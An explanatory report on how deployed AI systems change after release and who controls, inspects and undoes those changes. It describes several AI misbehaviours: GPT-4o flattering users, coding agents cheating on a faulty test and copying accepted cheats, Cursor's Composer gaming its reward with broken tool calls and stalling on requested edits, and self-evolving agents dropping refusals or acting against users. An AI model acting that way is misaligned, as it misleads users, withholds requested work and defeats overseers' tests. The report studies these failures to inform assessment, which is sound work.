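A developer that makes a global change has only one new state to test, but can still miss its faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Longterm Wiki.

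OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. It scores the model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

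Before the release, OpenAI ran standard tests of capability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no required test measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and these users seemed to like it. Such trials used thumbs-up ratings as one measure, so a model that had learned to get them could score well without giving better answers. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. It later called that decision wrong.

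The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could act this quickly because it could replace the new version with an earlier one for everyone, although this couldn't undo advice that people had already followed. If the same sycophancy had developed separately in millions of personal memories, there would have been no common version to restore, and the first complaints might have looked like isolated cases. Even with a shared version, the degree of sycophancy may have varied between users. OpenAI saw that a user's stored memory sometimes made it worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

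### Shared memories and skill libraries

A change that begins with one person can reach others through anything the system shares between them. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen without misuse, using an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the exchange in a shared memory. Later, a colleague who means the calendar year asks the same question. The agent applies the first user's definition without mentioning it, so the colleague has no reason to suspect the answer.

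Yang and colleagues tested this with agents running on GPT-4o, using two collections of hospital records and a Slack workspace. For each, they wrote conventions that suited one user but could mislead another, and paired them with related tasks that the agent completed correctly without them. A convention from the first user changed the later result in 60% of runs on one hospital collection, 71% on the other, and 57% on Slack. The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors, so these rates don't indicate how often the problem occurs in ordinary offices.

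They also tried a filter that rewrites each exchange before storage to remove personal conventions. It lowered the rate from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital collections. The memory there also held program code from earlier answers, which can carry a rounding rule or a definition even after the filter has cleaned the surrounding text. Ding and colleagues include "scope non-expansion" among the properties an agent's stored state should keep. For instance, a note that one user wrote for one task shouldn't become available to others merely because the software copied or summarised it.

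Keeping every memory private would prevent this, but agents could then no longer learn from other users' experience. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences separate. For example, a shared procedure might be to check the user's preferred naming style before writing code. The agent then looks up that style in the user's own memory. In a web navigation test with four models, sharing procedures raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points compared with agents that had only their own user's experience.

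Hu and colleagues also let agents see other people's preferences, labelled with their source and marked as non-binding. On a coding test scored out of 100, Gemma 4 26B averaged 58 when agents shared only procedures and 50 when they could also see these preferences. Qwen 3.6 27B dropped only two points. Labels therefore may not be enough to stop a model from applying one person's preferences to someone else.

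*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically updates every user's agent based on individual users' sessions. The system collects records of how different users' agents performed during the day, and another agent uses them to revise a shared library of skills. At night, the system runs the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day, and a model compares the results. If the new version does better, every user's agent receives it the next morning. The trial simulated eight users over six days.

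Ma and colleagues infer that the library can't get worse over time, because the system accepts only improvements. That holds only for task success and stable execution, the qualities the nightly comparison measures. A skill that finishes more tasks because it no longer asks for permission could pass the comparison. The change could take effect without any user having asked for it or knowing whose session it came from.

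### Local data in shared weights

Shared weights can spread a change more widely than a shared memory. In federated learning, hospitals or phones each train a model on their own data and send the weight updates, but not the data, to a server. The server combines the updates and returns the same model to every site. Hatherley and Sparrow consider this a way to eliminate variation between sites, and thus the need to assess each copy separately. It requires computing equipment and standard data formats that some hospitals can't afford. If a site needs extra software to convert its data, that software can reintroduce differences. Implants would also need to send and receive updates, which increases the risk of hacking and privacy breaches. Because every site receives the same model, errors in one hospital's data can affect patients at all the others.

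Training on user feedback creates a similar path. The ratings behind the GPT-4o update came from individual conversations, and the resulting weights served everyone. A later case at OpenAI began with an optional ChatGPT personality called "Nerdy", which used a system prompt that told the model to use playful language. OpenAI had also trained its models to follow that prompt by rewarding responses that sounded suitably nerdy.

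OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. After GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward scored the responses with those words higher.

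OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose in samples without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It thinks further training can reinforce such a habit, because developers reuse some of a model's own responses as examples for it to imitate. Many of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared. The parallel rise is good evidence of transfer, although a training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a more direct test.

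OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress these mentions.

The goblins were harmless, but the prompt and the reward differed in scope. The prompt affected only people who chose the personality, and they could switch it off, while the reward changed weights that everyone used. An assessor who classified the whole feature as a per-user setting would have tested it only with the setting on.

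### When agents copy each other

Behaviour can spread between agents even when nobody retrains them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to fool the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted 20,111 agents, including repeat counts where an agent worked for several rounds, and about four-fifths ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

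When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, whose members could read a shared record of each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 solo agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it. Among agents that saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

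Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although they had seen no cheat.

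The habit spread widely but mostly didn't last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had first worked with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. But an assessor who tested gpt-5.6-luna only by itself would have reported a 7% cheating rate, even though the model, with the same weights, cheated in nearly every case after seeing an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluations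 of such models let agents see other agents' graded work.

Warnings worked better when the record had not already marked the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the record had marked it as accepted.

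## Who or what drives the change?

Vaid planted the first cheat in the networks of agents, other agents wrote the code that their neighbours imitated, and software showed that code to each agent. The spread of cheating therefore had more than one controller. An assessor needs to identify all of them, because a party that can explain a change may be unable to stop it.

### Four roles

"Controller" covers four roles. Someone permits the change, by approving it or by building a product that allows such changes. Something triggers it, such as a date, a complaint or a remark in a conversation. Someone supplies its content, meaning the text, examples or ratings that determine how the system's behavior changes. Finally, a person or program puts the change into service, and it begins to affect answers.

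*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, divides an agent's updates in a similar way. Feedback from a task produces a set of candidate changes. A selection rule picks one or none, using a score for how useful the change looks and a check on whether anyone has authorised it. A last step commits the change, revises it, ignores it or quarantines it. The survey treats usefulness and authorisation separately because a change that helped with one task may still lack permission for wider use.

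| Change | Who permits it | What triggers it | Who supplies the content | Who or what puts it into service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a new version | The developer | A schedule, or a fault that users report | The developer's staff, and anyone whose data or ratings they train on | The developer |
| A customer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) | The developer, by offering the service, and the customer's managers | A need that the standard model doesn't meet | The customer, through its examples | The customer, by switching its product to the new model |
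| An assistant saves a user's preference | The developer, by building the memory, and the user, by leaving it on | Something the user says | The user, in the model's paraphrase | Software that adds the note to later conversations |
| An assistant retrieves a web page | The organisation that switched on web search | A question that calls for a search | The page's author | Software that copies the text into the context window |
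| An agent edits its own instructions | Whoever gave the agent write access to the file | Feedback, or the agent's review of a finished task | The agent's model, drawing on whatever it has read | Software that loads the file at the next start |

Whoever permits a change knows much less about its content in some rows than in others. A developer can test its own release before approving it. An organisation that switches on web search approves the use of pages it hasn't seen, including pages that have not been written yet, and whoever gives an agent write access approves all its future edits at once.

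### Access without approval

Even within a single company, the person who changes a system may not be authorised to do so. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, reprinted by VentureBeat, someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its policies and bypassed its review process for prompt edits.

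xAI reversed the edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how they had got past the review. It was also the second such case that year. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that in February an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt edit after Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and President Trump.

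Two months after the May incident, xAI itself changed Grok's prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. From outside, the May and July edits look alike. Both altered standing instructions on a political subject, and neither required changing the weights. They differ in whether the company approved them, which only a record of approvals can show.

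An assurance case that relies on the developer's control of the prompt therefore needs evidence that no one can change the live prompt without review. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check it only if the product loads the published file. If the product loads a separate copy, someone who can bypass review can change that copy without changing the published one.

### Cursor's training loops

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, approves and deploys each update to Composer, its model for programming tasks, but users' reactions shape what the update changes. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from their interactions with it, and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights to favour behaviour that earned higher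 rewards, runs automated tests on the new checkpoint, and deploys it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which can imitate a computer closely but not the person using it. Training on real interactions avoids the need to imitate the user. Updating the model quickly also helps, because this kind of training works best on data from the version being trained. Older data makes it more likely that training will push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

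In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delay fell by 10.3%. None of these figures measures safety. For example, an edit with a security hole may stay in the code because nobody has noticed the hole.

At the fastest pace Cursor reports, one release every five hours, it would produce about 1,750 versions a year. At that pace, 67 newer versions could come out while an outside institute spent two weeks testing one. If Cursor's tests compare each version only with the one before, the fifty small losses in the earlier refusal example could build up in about ten days. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would multiply the total.

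Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Composer sometimes made invalid tool calls, for example when trying to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded those examples from training. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Plausibly, each failure with a valid call made valid calls on such tasks less likely, while nothing discouraged broken ones. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

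In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This case was harder to recognise because programmers want such questions when a request is ambiguous. But the incentive to put off edits never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

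According to Jackson and colleagues, reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation but is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports. This is plausible for faults that users notice and dislike, but complaints won't reveal faults they can't see or behaviour they enjoy, such as the flattery that users' ratings may have encouraged in GPT-4o.

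Cursor had used the approach before on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

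0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion below that level. Deploying a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, so the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

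Cursor's reward rules did not penalize Tab for doing nothing or Composer for avoiding an edit. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back, but the same incentive led Composer to stop doing work that users had asked for. In both products, users supplied the reactions, but Cursor decided which ones counted as good. An assessor would therefore learn more from the reward rules than from any single user's data.

### Agents that change themselves

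Cursor's staff choose the rewards and can read the test results before a release. A self-evolving agent does more of this work alone, using its own experience to revise its memory, tools or weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four routes by which such agents might become less safe. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm.

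| Route | What they tested | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 70B and a computer-use model, after training on tasks they generated or on their own recent failures | The same models before that training | Safety fell in every model, though not in every risk category for the computer-use model |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B, with strategies it had drawn from three rounds of programming work | The same model without the strategies | It refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% |
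| Tools | Eight models that could write a tool for one task and reuse it in a riskier one | None | 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B, in a sequence of steps that software had optimised for coding scores | The original single-step workflow | It refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3% |

The 45-point drop in refusals on the memory route overstates the rise in harm, because the share of malicious requests that succeeded rose only from 0.6% to 20.6%, leaving 25% of requests neither refused nor successful. On the workflow route, the optimised version had the model write three answers and then choose one. The model tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for malicious code could also be the most harmful. In the tools result, agents often wrote vulnerable tools, but there is no earlier measurement to show whether they got worse. The 76%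 figure in the paper's introduction is for the worst model, GPT-4o.

In a second memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and customer ratings, and gave each to a model with a new request. Seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment shows that such memories can mislead a model, but not how often agents would collect them on their own. The researchers also simulated a customer-service agent that built up its own memory. It stayed stable until it refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, though a test at round 50 would have missed the problem.

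In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a team with some of the same members, repeated the 40-case design on 11 newer models. They found that memory made ten of them less safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in every case, with or without memory. This time, the other ten models sometimes acted unsafely even without memory, doing so 40% to 80% of the time in the sales cases.

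A separate group, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), got a similar result with harmless experience alone. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, they let seven models store experience from ordinary web and household tasks, without changing the models' weights. On three safety benchmarks, the share of harmful requests carried out then rose for every model, by roughly 2 to 14 percentage points. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of equal length. On one benchmark, GPT-4o complied with 37% of harmful requests at first, 51% with the experience, and 38% with the extra instructions.

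Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the memories being records of completed tasks, which encourage an agent to act when it should refuse. When the agents also stored records of refusals, they did less harm but refused more harmless requests.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABench* that Shao and colleagues didn't establish that self-evolution caused the failures, rather than chance or some other factor. Das and colleagues paired each self-updating agent with one that couldn't update and gave both the same safety tests. The updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the others failed 833 (24%). Without the comparison, an observer might have blamed updating for all 1,105 failures.

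Their more striking result, 316 failures against none in 720 tests, comes from cases that a search procedure had selected for that contrast. The same search generated the larger set of tests, so the eight-point gap may also be larger than the gap in ordinary use. In the 720 selected tests, updating also raised the share of completed tasks from 36% to 47%.

Self-editing doesn't always reduce safety. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and allowed them to rewrite the file containing their core instructions during that time. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks on each, using instructions hidden in web pages. All four resisted more attacks than before. Two resisted only one more, but for Qwen3-32B the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10. Liu and colleagues think this happened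 because Moltbook had an unusually large number of posts about security. Whether self-editing makes an agent more or less safe seems to depend on what the agent reads and what feedback it gets, so an assessor needs to examine those as well as the editing mechanism.

### A good proposal may never run

The software that chooses which version of an agent to run may keep an unsafe version even when the agent has written a safe one. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined writing and choosing versions separately, using small programs that language models repeatedly edited to cut costs. The original program checks a user's permission before every protected action. An edited version saves the answer and checks again only when the user's access token changes. This version passes every test until the service introduces a new kind of permission that an administrator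 can revoke without changing the token. It then continues to act for users who have lost their permission.

After this rule change, the selection software still ranked programs by their old test scores. In 22 of 48 runs it kept an unsafe program in service, although each of those runs had a correct program in its archive. When Zhang and colleagues updated the scores, no unsafe program remained in service on the original tests. On a separate set of tests, 3 did, compared with 25 under the old scores.

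They also varied which program had to pass the current tests. When only the starting point for the next edit had to pass, 22 of 72 runs still ended with an unsafe program in service. When the program in service had to pass, no runs ended with an unsafe one on the original tests. So the program in service needs its own check, even if the starting point for the next edit has passed.

A second fault was in the rule for rejected updates. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program when every proposal failed left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while returning to the original program restored safe behaviour each time. These were small programs with clear right answers, but any product that updates itself needs a rule for what to run when every option fails.

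### Content from outside

People outside the company can also supply the content of a change, even when the company decides whether the system learns from the public and can switch it off. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from talking to people. Within a day users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked.

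Tay is an imperfect example of adaptation, because users produced some of its worst posts by telling it to repeat their words. A frozen system with a repeat function would have done the same. Tay's abusive posts were visible immediately, but text that someone plants in an agent's memory may have no effect until a much later session.

In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store information from the authority to let it influence a decision. For example, an assistant may need to save a supplier's email without treating a sentence in it as an instruction to pay an invoice.

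In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how outside content becomes part of an agent's own procedures. In each run, an agent worked through 18 tasks, nine of them malicious, and saved skills along the way. The assumed attacker could write the malicious tasks but could not directly change the skill library. The agent then received three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the library.

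The researchers tried 21 combinations of agent software and skill-learning method, and all of them saved unsafe skills. In 15, the agent then caused harm in the new session. All 21 used the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7, so this result doesn't show whether agents using other models would do the same. For one agent, checking skills both when it saved them and when it retrieved them reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%.

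The attacker and the agent both drove this change. The attacker supplied the harmful step, while the agent turned it into a general procedure and applied it to someone else's work. Blocking the attacker's account afterwards wouldn't remove the skill.

### Notice, evidence and the power to stop

An assessor who knows the four roles can work out whom to ask about a change. Whoever permits the change can usually give notice of it, whoever supplies or processes the content tends to hold the evidence, and whoever puts the change into service can usually stop it.

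| Controller | Who can give notice | Who holds the evidence | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, before release | The developer, in training records and test results | The developer, for everyone |
| Deploying organisation | The organisation, before it switches over | The organisation has its examples and reasons; the developer may have the weights and training logs | The organisation, or the developer by withdrawing access |
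| User | Usually nobody beforehand, though the product can alert the user when it saves a note | The company that stores the memory; only the user may know whether a note is true | The user, if the product offers a delete button, or the company |
| Environment | Usually nobody | The operator, if it keeps a copy of what the system read | The operator, by blocking the source or the tool |
| The system itself | Software that reports each edit, if someone has built it | Logs and old versions of the files, if the agent can't alter them | Whoever controls write access and decides which version runs |

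Notice of changes is most useful when there are few of them. Cursor could announce each of 1,750 Composer versions a year, but no customer could examine them all. It would be more practical to describe the process in advance, including the rewards, the tests and the limits on what may change, and then announce any changes to these. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) similarly argues that audits usually examine the current behaviour of agents that modify themselves, but that long-term safety depends on the learning system that will produce their later behaviour.

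Evidence about what caused a change is often divided between parties. If a customer's fine-tuned model starts giving dangerous advice, the customer can look for bad examples in its data, but it may need the developer to find out whether the base model changed at the same time. Their contract should therefore require both to keep records and share them. A self-editing agent's records should be stored where the agent can't write. Its tests need similar protection, since an agent that can change them may approve its own mistakes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats reliable safety evaluation as an unsolved problem when a system and its evaluator change together.

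Stopping a change also requires control over every place where it has taken effect. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a GPT-4.1 mini agent a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let it build up memories under that description. Tallam then restored the original, more cautious text but kept the memories. On a scale of how strongly its answers showed the decisive style, the agent scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change, and 5.4 with the original text restored, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The test used only five tasks and another model as the judge, and Tallam wrote both descriptions, so it provides little evidence of how far agents drift when they edit themselves. But it shows how someone with full control over an agent's instructions could restore them exactly without restoring its earlier behaviour.

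## Can the change be inspected and undone?

Tallam could restore the agent's original instructions because a copy existed, and could compare the agent's behaviour with an earlier score to see that it had only partly recovered. With other changes too, what people can undo depends largely on what they kept beforehand, and they have to inspect the system to find out whether the undo worked.

### Noticing, seeing and predicting

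Inspecting a change means noticing that the system has changed, identifying what changed, and predicting how its answers will differ. Some changes are easy to see, but their effects are hard to predict. If a colleague adds "Be concise" to CodeBot's system prompt, the edit appears in the file's history and is quick to read. But nobody can tell from those two words whether CodeBot will start leaving out security warnings.

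| Change | Noticing it | Seeing what changed | Predicting its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Easy for whoever stores the prompt; outsiders see only the answers | Anyone with both versions can compare them line by line | Requires tests, because a single sentence can alter many answers |
| Memory entry | The product can announce each note, though a busy agent may write thousands | The note is usually readable, but its origin may be missing | Depends on which later requests cause the system to retrieve it |
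| Adapter | A checksum of the file reveals any change | The numbers mean nothing to a reader; the training examples may help | Run the same tests with the adapter attached and detached |
| Full weight update | A checksum of the weights reveals any change | As for an adapter, with far more numbers | Run broad tests on the old and new checkpoints |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so changing the file almost always changes the code. Only people with access to the file can use a checksum to detect changes, and customers of a hosted model don't have that access.

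Adapters are easier to test than full updates because anyone who can switch an adapter off can compare the model with and without it. With a full update, only someone who has the previous checkpoint can make that comparison. Tests for both should cover much more than the behavior the training was meant to change. When OpenAI rewarded a nerdy style, for example, its model also mentioned goblins in answers that had nothing to do with that style.

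Ding and colleagues compared the public documentation of several products with memory. ChatGPT users can view, edit and delete saved memories, and Microsoft Copilot users can ask the assistant what it remembers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps its memory in files whose location shows whether a note applies to a user or a project. But public controls rarely show which earlier notes a memory came from or which actions it influenced.

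For predicting effects, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes a simple statistic. Let o₁(x) and o₂(x) be the kinds of outcome that the old and new versions choose for a request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The drift between the versions is

D = Pr[o₁(x) ≠ o₂(x)],

which an assessor estimates on a fixed set of test requests. Suppose CodeBot's new version answers 30 of 1,000 requests that the old one declined, and declines 30 that the old one answered. It declines as often as before, but D is 6%, and the assessor knows which 60 requests to read.

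D misses changes in content. If CodeBot answers the same requests as before but its code now has a security hole, D is zero. D also needs a baseline, because a model that answers with some randomness can respond differently to the same request. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from March and June 2023, they also asked the same version the same questions again. The answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

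### What a version name identifies

A customer checking whether a hosted model has changed might start with its name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, distinguishes aliases such as "gpt-4o", which may move to a newer version without notice, from dated snapshots such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which are supposed to stay fixed. Changes behind an alias can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

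Even a dated name identifies only part of a system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that a model's public name refers to a service that the provider assembles for each request. The provider can update any part of that service, including its misuse filters, hardware and serving software, without changing the name. They call a name stable over a context, such as a month, a country or a group of users, if it refers to the same configuration throughout that context. Without that stability, a safety finding may be true of the system that evaluators tested, but nobody can establish whether that system is the one in use.

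This uncertainty can also hamper investigations. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in several jurisdictions took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which later corrected the fault.

Some providers attach extra information to each response. OpenAI attaches a code called the system fingerprint, which Ristea and Mavroudis consider the most detailed identifier available. They collected 69,600 fingerprint observations under six model names over two months, and concluded that none of the names, including the dated snapshots, was stable enough to rely on. A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the answers changed, since the provider may only have updated its servers. But when one appears, customers can't confirm that they are still using the configuration that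 somebody tested.

Keeping a model's weights fixed doesn't guarantee that its behavior won't change. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude 4.6-generation model behaved differently under the same identifier. When the researchers requested a low level of reasoning in June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. Later, the same request produced no reasoning. One measured component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The study recommends recording the date of every test as well as the model's name.

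*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case with a dated GPT-4o snapshot. An effect that averaged 1.18 on the study's scale in eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The study concludes that OpenAI must have silently changed the model. That is possible, but a fault in the serving software or the test itself could also produce an exact zero in every run. The study confirms only that the protocol and model name were the same.

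### Detecting unannounced changes

Outsiders can check a hosted model for changes by sending it the same requests repeatedly. Some services make this easier by returning log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of several possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and compares the average log probabilities from two periods. To judge whether the difference exceeds chance, the test repeatedly shuffles the samples between the two periods and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

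In tests on 290 deliberately altered small models, this method could detect as little as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Adapters were harder to detect. After one training step on one of the models, an adapter had changed the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary training had.

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Almost all of them affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be more stable. The researchers set a high detection threshold, so they may have missed smaller changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. They found no suspected changes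 on OpenAI's 19 services, and the dated GPT-4o snapshot that apparently changed in 2026 had shown no detectable change between June and December 2025.

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answers. It sets the model's randomness to its minimum, so that the model should always choose the most probable token. For some inputs, two tokens are nearly tied, and tiny numerical differences on the server determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

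A tie between two tokens can appear broken by chance. If the tokens are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will all match with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The researchers therefore averaged over five inputs with tied tokens. When monitoring real services, they counted a change only if the difference from the original answers stayed small for at least four days and then stayed large for at least four days.

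They found 8 such changes among 53 services in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who relied on the model's name instead of reading the changelog would have assumed that the old model was still in use.

Providers can also miss faults in their own services. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

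A provider may also send only some requests to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this by measuring how unlikely each response would be from the advertised model. Honest providers use different settings, such as more randomness or a default system prompt, which tend to shift all the responses together. The method adjusts for that shift, then counts the responses that still look unusual.

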